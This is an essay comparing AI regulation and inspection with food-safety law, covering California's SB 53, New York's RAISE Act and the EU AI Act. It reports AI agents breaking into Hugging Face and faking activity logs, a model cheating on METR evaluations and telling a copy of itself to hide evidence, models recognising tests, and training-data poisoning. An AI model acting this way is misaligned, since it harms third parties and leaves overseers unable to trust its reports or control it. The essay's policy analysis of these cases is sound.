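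Congress has already tried inspecting a dangerous new technology without a safety standard. After repeated steamboat boiler explosions in the 1820s and 1830s, it required inspections of hulls and boilers in 1838. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them a fee for each inspection. The Act called for skilled and competent inspectors but did not provide training, specify a test or define a sound boiler. An inspector could certify a boiler after just looking it over, and the explosions continued.

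A second Act followed in 1852, after several more disasters. It limited boiler pressure, required inspectors to test boilers with water at higher than working pressure, and made engineers and pilots get licences. It also set up a board of supervising inspectors, who met to agree on common rules. Deaths from explosions fell, although steamboats remained dangerous. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to run experiments on why boilers burst. It had published its main findings before Congress passed the first Act in 1838, but Congress left nearly all of them out of the law.

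AI evaluators are in some ways better placed than the inspectors of 1838. Many of them are skilled researchers, and they found real weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies repaired. But nobody knows whether a second team would have found the same ones. OpenAI's new programme will not show this, because each of its four assessors has a separate focus. Two of them could spend a month independently testing the same safeguard, then publish how far their findings overlapped. This would cost little and would give legislators the first measurement of how reliable an AI inspection is.

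## Disclosure: published safety plans, incident reports and grades

An inspection changes little if nobody outside the company learns the result. Diners can see a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window, and reporters and researchers can look up the violations behind it, which New York City publishes online. When a cook has hepatitis A, the manager has to tell the health department but doesn't have to tell the diners.

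A restaurant hygiene grade is meant to improve conduct by sending customers away from dirty kitchens. Detailed public records depend on a much smaller group of readers, who can understand them and then embarrass the company, sue it or decline to invest in it. A confidential report lets officials step in, and companies may include things they would never publish. American laws on frontier AI rely on published documents and confidential reports, and contain no grades.

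### Grade cards in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence for posted grades comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and by January 1998 the county was issuing grade cards. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie published a study of the effects, using inspection scores, restaurants' revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions.

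Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Jin and Leslie argued that diners switching restaurants could not explain the whole fall in admissions, so the kitchens must have become cleaner.

In 2019 Daniel Ho, who ran the paired-inspection experiment in Seattle, re-examined the illness figures with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader. They expanded the hospital data, added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, and no longer found the 20% effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grade cards were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high in the years that Jin and Leslie used as their baseline.

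Suppose a county normally has 100 cases a year, an outbreak raises that to 125, and the outbreak ends just as the county introduces grades. Cases would then fall by 20%, from 125 to 100, even if the grades did nothing. Ho and his colleagues checked for this by analysing other Southern Californian counties as if they had also introduced grading in 1998. They found the same apparent benefit there, although none of those counties had changed its grading.

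Their re-analysis was about illness, so Jin and Leslie may still be right that diners pay attention to grades. The higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, because an inspector who knows that one point separates a B from an A may round up, and scores in Los Angeles bunched just above the cutoff. A later study of New York City, which introduced grades in 2010, found that salmonella infections then fell about 5% a year faster than in the rest of the state. But that study also compared places, so some other change in the city may explain the difference. The evidence that posted grades prevent illness is therefore much weaker than their reputation suggests.

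### What a grade for a model would measure

The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, already grades AI companies. In the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute concluded in the latest edition that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. The index mostly judges companies' policies, promises and published tests, so it is closer to a grade for a restaurant chain's management than for one kitchen.

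A grade for a model would have to combine largely unrelated behaviours. One model might refuse every request about pathogens but flatter a suicidal teenager, while another might do the reverse. If both got a B, a parent or a biosecurity official would learn very little from the grade. Restaurant grades also combine different problems, such as mouse droppings and a missing thermometer, but nearly all of them affect the risk that the food will make someone ill.

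Differences in capability also make grading harder. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon would deserve an A for safety without any safeguards, while a much more capable model might have excellent safeguards and still be more dangerous. An official could grade either the remaining risk or how well the company had managed it, and the two grades could easily rank the two models in opposite order.

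Even an accurate grade might not change what customers buy. Diners avoid a restaurant with a C grade because they might get sick. But most customers of a model with poor protection against bioweapons would never be harmed by it, and some might prefer it because it refused fewer requests. A bad grade would also attract the few people who wanted a weapon.

A grade makes more sense when the person at risk is a child using the product, because a parent can respond by choosing another chatbot. Common Sense Media, a non-profit group that reviews films and games for parents, rated Google's Gemini "high risk" for children and teenagers in 2025. Such a rating would help with Tegmark's example of an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, but would hardly help with his example of bioweapons.

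### The case against making companies disclose

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, American law professors, think that mandated disclosure usually fails. In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they say disclosure works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Most people do not read it. A separate study of online software shops found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

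Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that shorter forms would solve the problem. A mortgage or a cancer treatment is complicated, so a simple form leaves out what the reader needs to know. Even good forms compete for attention with hundreds of others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider suspect that legislators like disclosure because it is cheap, offends few people and looks like action, so it can take the place of a rule that would work better.

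The criticism has some force when applied to AI. A developer's account of a new model can run to hundreds of pages, and hardly anyone who uses the model to write emails will open it. The document would fail if its purpose were to help these users choose a chatbot.

But disclosure can work even if few people read it, as long as companies expect those few to cause trouble. In 2006 the FDA began to require food labels to list trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Many manufacturers changed their recipes rather than print an embarrassing number, so shoppers who never read a label benefited as well. (Some cities were also banning trans fats at about that time, so the label does not deserve all the credit.)

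Factory pollution reports are a closer parallel to AI reports. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. Few neighbours study the figures, but journalists ranked the worst polluters, and the economist James Hamilton found that listed companies lost an average of about $4 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Reported releases roughly halved over the next decade. Some of that fall probably came from changes in how factories estimated their releases, a persistent problem when companies measure themselves.

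So Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem right about ordinary users but less persuasive about experts. Researchers at METR, for example, read Anthropic's risk report closely and said that one of its arguments lacked adequate support. Such scrutiny helps only if the company publishes claims precise enough to criticise and someone cares about the criticism.

### California's SB 53

California wrote its law for readers of this kind. After vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), bases its principles on "trust but verify". Because companies know far more about their models than officials do, the state would let them design their own precautions but would make them show their evidence and let others check it. The report uses tobacco as one of its historical warnings, because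 cigarette companies knew much more about the dangers than they told the public.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi with a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in useless rules, and those who wait may act too late. Requiring companies to produce evidence lets legislators act early without guessing the right technical rule. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends the law on similar grounds, because there are no agreed standards yet for dangerous AI behaviour.

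The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, which earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. They must:

- publish a safety framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide on safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights and handle risks from internal use;
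- follow that framework and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, summarising the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report on each model's intended uses and restrictions. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details, but they must say what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

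Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major companies were already publishing frameworks. The main change is that a company now breaks the law if it quietly stops publishing or ignores its own plan. It can still weaken the plan if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Publication also doesn't show whether a plan is any good. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a federal law should also let agencies set minimum safety measures.

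The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns that in about 13 minutes. An earlier version would have allowed $10 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an accident would apparently face no fine under it.

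SB 53 is weaker on the "verify" part of the slogan than on the "trust" part. It requires companies to say how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any or to let officials in. Illinois has since added compulsory audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

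### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final version drops that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

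New York's and California's requirements differ slightly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The words "in detail" could matter if a company published a framework that stated good intentions but few specifics. New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, so officials may be able to specify how much detail is enough.

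In one respect, the RAISE Act is closer to a restaurant permit than SB 53 is. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers details such as ownership and contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. This is registration rather than approval, since nobody has to judge the model safe. But the companies will pay for a supervisor they did not choose, as in the better inspection systems.

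| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports incidents | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
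| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company knows or has good reason to believe | "Without undue delay" |
| Danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Congress may replace some of the two states' rules. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes a draft federal bill, GAAIA, with similar disclosure and incident-reporting duties.

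### An attack that nobody had to report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The only category that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

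OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected it and both companies chose to disclose it. Mission Local also reported that SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

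Some press accounts attribute this to an exemption for safety tests, but the statute's exemption covers only the deception category, and only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs. One could therefore argue that the exemption did not apply, and that the question was whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it did, and has an obvious incentive to conclude that it did not.

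Food law sets a lower threshold for reporting by factories. Since 2009, companies that make or store food have had to tell the FDA within 24 hours if there is a reasonable probability that a product will cause serious illness or death, even if nobody is ill yet. The FDA can also make the company warn its suppliers and customers. SB 53 doesn't require developers to warn the victim of an attack, so Hugging Face had to find the intruders itself. California does require companies to notify people whose personal data hackers have stolen from them. In a case like this one, the company that suffered the break-in could have a duty to notify the public, while the company whose agents broke in had none.

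But the food rule has an exemption that AI companies would like. A factory need not report contamination if it caused the problem itself, caught it before the food went to anyone else, and then corrected it or destroyed the food. This is sensible for food because the contamination never reaches consumers. Officials have more reason to want reports of near misses in AI, because other developers may learn something about their own models from one that nearly escapes. The July attack would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because the agents had already got out of the developer's systems.

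The obvious fix is to make developers report any serious unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers should have to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Monitoring is useful, but developers would also need to report the results to the state. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office, but a break-in at another company is serious enough to report.

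Developers have published frameworks and model reports under SB 53, often within the long "system cards" they were already releasing. The public does not know how many incidents they have reported, because the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The state will produce its first anonymised summary in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

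No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, and that the wording was ambiguous. This is roughly how disclosure to experts should work, since outsiders could compare the company's promise with its product. The dispute also shows how a company can benefit from wording its promise loosely. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which may show how effective the law's other provisions are.

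California officials seem to agree that disclosure is only a start. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November they recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

### The European duty to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Serious damage can qualify even if it is far below $1 billion.

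The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The five-day category comes closest to the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 has no comparable requirement unless somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous.

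European law also has a gap for unreleased models. The duties apply to companies that put a model on the EU market, and the Act's introductory text suggests that a model used only internally may not count, provided it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. An experimental model that breaks out of a test may therefore be outside the rules until its developer sells it, though a company whose model had attacked a European website would struggle to call the use purely internal. Hijacking a website might also not count as "serious harm to property".

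CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the European rules, warns that governments still disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation. If each government counts different things, they also can't combine their reports to see whether incidents are becoming more common.

### Can the state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts give it more leeway to make businesses disclose facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Food businesses have lost several cases on this basis. In 2009 a federal appeals court let New York City make chain restaurants print calorie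 counts on their menus, and in 2014 another upheld labels saying which country meat came from.

Companies have had more success challenging disclosure rules in court when the required statement looked like an opinion or an admission of wrongdoing. In 2015 the court that had upheld the meat labels rejected a rule that made manufacturers say their products had not been found "conflict free" if they might contain minerals that financed war in central Africa. In 2024 another appeals court ruled against a Texas law that made booksellers rate books by their sexual content, because rating a book requires judgement.

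Two 2024 California cases are more worrying for SB 53. In one, the social media company X challenged a law that made platforms report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and extremism. In the other, an industry group challenged a requirement that companies assess in writing how their online services might harm children. The federal appeals court for California found both requirements probably unconstitutional. It objected to the assessments even though they would stay confidential, because companies would still have to give the government their opinions on a contested subject.

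An AI developer could say much the same about a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. California could reply that SB 53 concerns physical danger from a product and lets developers choose their own methods and thresholds, whereas the 2024 laws made companies take positions on lawful speech. This seems a good reply, but no court appears to have tested it. Incident reports should be safer from such a challenge because they mostly contain dates and events.

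The legal strength of a grading requirement would depend on who awarded the grade. A restaurant's card displays the health department's grade, and diners know that the owner did not write it. A state that made developers grade their own models would be much closer to Texas, which required booksellers to rate the books they sold. The state would be in a stronger legal position if it awarded the grade itself, but its officials would then have to test the model.

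## Why a general-purpose model is harder to inspect than a kitchen

Officials who tested and graded models themselves would face several problems that restaurant inspectors do not. Some of these problems would make an inspection nearly worthless, while others would only change what the inspector should look at. Critics of the food comparison tend to treat them all as one objection, that AI is too different from food to inspect.

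### Motors and blenders

Nearly everything that can go wrong in a kitchen ends with someone eating food that is unsafe for them. A general-purpose model has no comparable end product. The same model might check a hospital's prescriptions and write a school's newsletter, and a mistake that is trivial in the newsletter could kill a patient in the hospital. An inspector who sees only the model doesn't know which jobs it will do.

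Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, concludes that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum, he compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a car. Officials can list what might go wrong with a blender and write rules for it, but they can say little of use about the safety of motors in general. Horsepower is a poor guide to a motor's danger, because 2-horsepower and 100-horsepower motors could both run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng thinks the amount of computation used to train a model is an equally poor guide.

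He still wants regulation. He would demand more transparency from companies with many users, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do much more harm than a research project with 100. He also asks whether AI boyfriends and girlfriends are manipulating people for profit, which is close to Tegmark's example, and worries that the public would find out only by luck.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, including Daniel Ho, who ran the restaurant experiment in Seattle, see a similar difficulty with licensing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they say it is hard to define a standard for a model without reference to its application. They also suggest that officials worried about bioweapons might do better to control laboratories and suppliers of raw materials. A supplier that screens its orders protects the public whether a buyer learned from a textbook or a chatbot.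 Guha and colleagues doubted that models added much to what was already in libraries. They were writing about the models of 2023, so that part of their argument needs fresh evidence.

Dean Ball told Tegmark that AI rules should apply where people use the technology, but he has also supplied much of the argument against that view. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written before Ball joined the White House, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan point out that some of the most worrying hazards, such as a tendency to deceive people, would arise during training. A hospital or bank that bought the model could seldom detect these hazards and might be the victim. Rules about how buyers use a model would not help them much if it defrauded them.

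Rules about how AI is used can also be surprisingly burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as those about jobs and loans. They think a business could have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

But they don't want officials to concentrate on models either. They agree with Ng about computing thresholds, and note that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, beat many larger ones at programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed bill. They add that two models can be more dangerous together than apart. For example, an inspector who examined each model alone could pass both a very capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weak model that knows a lot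 about them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, such as any that spends over $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. They compare it to a bank, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A restaurant is more like a bank in this respect than like a pill, which rarely becomes more dangerous because of anything its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

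The variety of uses therefore rules out a certificate saying that a model is safe for everything. An inspector can still check for particular dangers, or examine how the company trains, guards and monitors its models. Ng's analogy also fails for models that are still being tested. He describes a model under test in a data centre as essentially mathematics, which becomes an application only when engineers build a product with it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still undergoing tests.

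### Food has thermometers

Heating chicken to 165°F kills all but about one in ten million of its salmonella bacteria within seconds. Two inspectors with working thermometers will get nearly the same reading from the same chicken, and that reading helps them judge whether people will get sick. Laboratories can also count bacteria, and European rules allow up to 100 listeria per gram in some ready-to-eat foods.

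AI evaluators have no standards as settled as a kitchen inspector's. Guha and colleagues find no technical consensus on what to measure and no clear path towards one. METR's trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter.

METR often summarises a model's ability as a "time horizon". As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, evaluators give the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. They then estimate the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that would take that person ten hours.

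When METR (2026) tried this with Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended mostly on what METR did with such attempts:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal practice | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
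| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Each scoring method is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it may have shown considerable skill in getting round it. Leaving out the cheating also removes several of the longest and most informative tasks. If a law had required special approval for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, whether Sol needed approval would have depended on the scoring method.

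METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. But it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI, the company under examination, had supplied. The time horizon also measures what a model can do, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A model might be able to finish a week's programming but have no tendency to misuse that ability.

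Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in July 2023 that models should pass safety tests before release, but warned that the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He also said that it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely, and that wide release created the risk.

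Without a reliable measure, a pass mark for models would be largely arbitrary. Inspectors could still find many problems, as federal meat inspectors did while working mainly by sight, touch and smell from 1906 until the 1990s. They could reject a visibly diseased carcass, but they could not see salmonella on a healthy-looking one. Similarly, AI inspectors can catch a model that cheats openly or a company that ignores its own alarms, but they should be much more cautious about declaring a model safe.

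### When the model recognises the test

Models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, and they may then behave better than they would in ordinary use.

Restaurant owners also behave better when they expect an inspection, so inspectors arrive unannounced to keep them from knowing when to start. Surprise would not help with a model that can recognise a test from the test itself.

Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia noticed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and European regulators later added road tests to the laboratory ones. For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is examining records of what a model did in normal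 use.

Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected some of it and told METR. METR found that reassuring, because it meant the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since training might have taught the model to avoid detection rather than to behave. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A food inspector who finds fewer mouse droppings than last year can usually assume there are fewer mice, but an AI inspector who finds less misbehaviour cannot assume that the model is behaving better.

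According to METR, ordinary testing before release cannot settle which explanation is right, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. This difference therefore makes an inspection nearly useless if officials only question a finished model. It is less of a problem for an embedded assessment, whose evaluators can read internal records and ask how the company trained the model. But a model that behaved well whenever anyone might be watching, including during its ordinary work, could defeat that kind of inspection too.

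### What ten thousand clean tests show

Even if evaluators agree on what counts as a failure and the model behaves naturally during testing, it could pass all 10,000 tests and still fail many times in public use.

Surgeons ran into the same arithmetic in the 1990s, when some claimed that nobody had died or suffered complications in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a surgeon with no disasters so far may have done too few operations to meet one. The rule they recommended gives an upper limit on the risk. If a model fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

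(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For large *n*, the answer is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, evaluators would need about three billion clean tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) say in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in public use answer billions a day.

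The 300,000 figure is an upper limit on failures, not the expected number. A model that never failed would also pass 10,000 tests, and so would most models that failed once in a million uses. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire when used in further calculations. A regulator who treated the upper limit as the expected number of failures would ban every model that had passed only 10,000 tests, however safe it was.

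The calculation also depends on optimistic assumptions. The tests must be independent, so 10,000 slight variations on one question count for far fewer than 10,000 tests. The tests must also resemble what users will ask, the evaluators must notice every failure, and the model must stay the same after release. Attackers make it especially doubtful that the tests will resemble real use, because they search for a request that works and then repeat or share it. The true number of failures could then exceed 300,000 even though the arithmetic is correct.

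An inspector who asks each question only once can also miss harmful answers, because models usually choose their answers partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, freely available models. One model gave a harmful answer to fewer than 2% of the requests when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times. These models were much weaker than frontier models and may have had weaker safeguards, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a single refusal is still poor evidence that a model will always refuse.

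Better statistics can close part of the gap. Angell and colleagues estimated the odds of rare harmful answers with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured how close a model came to failing on each question and extrapolated from the worst cases. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This accuracy is useful for a company deciding whether to add a safeguard, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones.

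The same arithmetic applies to food testing. In the United States, a maker of powdered infant formula tests 60 samples from each batch for salmonella. If one portion in 1,000 were contaminated, all 60 samples would come back clean about 94% of the time. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on hazard plans, which control how they make the food, and use tests to check that the controls are working. In both industries, testing the finished product is weak proof of safety when failures are rare. But AI developers have no process that removes dangerous behaviour as dependably as pasteurisation kills the bacteria that dairies worry about.

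How much the remaining failures matter depends on what they are. A single reply that supplied the missing step for a biological weapon might be worse than 300,000 rude replies.

### One defect in every copy

Inspecting a restaurant just before it opens is early enough, because it can't poison the public until it starts serving. But a frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. That is a reason to inspect earlier, during training and internal use, rather than to abandon inspection.

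Scale makes a bigger difference. Suppose 1,000 restaurants each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. About ten will fail each day, and all 1,000 will practically never fail together. Now suppose 1,000 businesses depend on one model, which has a 1% chance each day of a defect that stops them all. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 businesses fail at once about every 100 days. A city's hospitals can cope with ten failures a day much better than with 1,000 at once.

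Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a model used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker might hide malicious text in its training data that would make the model malfunction after a later event triggered the fault. This could disrupt systems across the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

The food industry has a milder version of this problem, because contaminated food can spread only as fast as lorries carry it. The dirty factory in Blakely made people ill in most American states because its peanut products went into thousands of other foods.

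Copying also helps the inspector. A health department has to visit every kitchen in the city because inspecting one reveals little about the next. An evaluator who finds a fault in a model has found it in every copy, and the developer can repair all the copies on its own servers at once, though not those that people have downloaded as open weights. A thorough inspection of one frontier model is therefore worth much more than that of one restaurant, but a mistake in it can also do much more harm.

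### Whether ordinary regulation is too weak

Food regulators have written many of their rules in response to outbreaks. In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. The chain had cooked its burgers to the temperature that federal guidance then recommended, 140°F. The FDA soon raised the recommended temperature to 155°F, and the next year the Department of Agriculture made it illegal to sell raw ground beef contaminated with that strain. These sensible reforms were possible because the outbreak was small enough for everyone else to carry on and learn from it.

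Some people who are very worried about AI think that rules modelled on food safety, as in Tegmark's comparison, would be too weak. Food regulators reduce harm without eliminating it. By an official estimate from 2011, contaminated food still makes about 48 million Americans ill each year and kills about 3,000, more than a century after the Acts of 1906. A similar record would be unacceptable for AI accidents that could kill most of humanity, because there might be no chance to correct the rules after the first one.

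Even supporters of regulation expect it to fail sometimes. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei told senators that evaluators would probably pass an unsafe system at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, so the government also needed a way to recall models. A recall would help with accidents that leave time for one. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, estimated that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He added that some risk would remain, partly because some people would break the rules, and he asked for research into defences as well.

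A hundredfold reduction in risk would be a great achievement, but whether it would be enough depends on how high the risk was without regulation. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year without regulation, it would be about 63% over a century, and Bengio's reduction would lower that to about 1%. The 1% a year is only an illustration, and the factor of 100 is Bengio's own rough estimate. On these numbers, someone could reasonably think both that regulation was extremely valuable and that the remaining risk was still too high.

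Stuart Russell told the same hearing what a stricter standard might look like. As he recalled it, nuclear regulators first allowed designs that would have one major core accident per reactor in 10,000 years, the figure Tegmark used against Ball, and later asked for one in a million years and then one in ten million. With about 400 reactors running worldwide, the first standard would mean an accident somewhere about every 25 years. Russell said engineers had improved on that rate because they understood their materials and designs, and that AI researchers were only beginning to understand theirs in the same way.

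Ng thinks this worry is misplaced. To illustrate, he multiplies three guesses about the next 100 years: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other leading systems fail to spot or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to succeed. The product is one in ten million. If that is close to right, ordinary regulation is more than strong enough.

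Ng's method is useful for showing which guess matters, but it gives the right answer only if each step's probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A defect that makes one AI system dangerous could also make the others less likely to stop it. About 700 agents joined the July attack, though they were mostly copies of one model, and Ng is counting on rival systems to raise the alarm. If the second and third steps each had a 50% chance once the first had happened, the result would be one in 4,000. Nobody has good evidence for either set of numbers, so Ng's estimate is a weak reply to people who start from a different guess.

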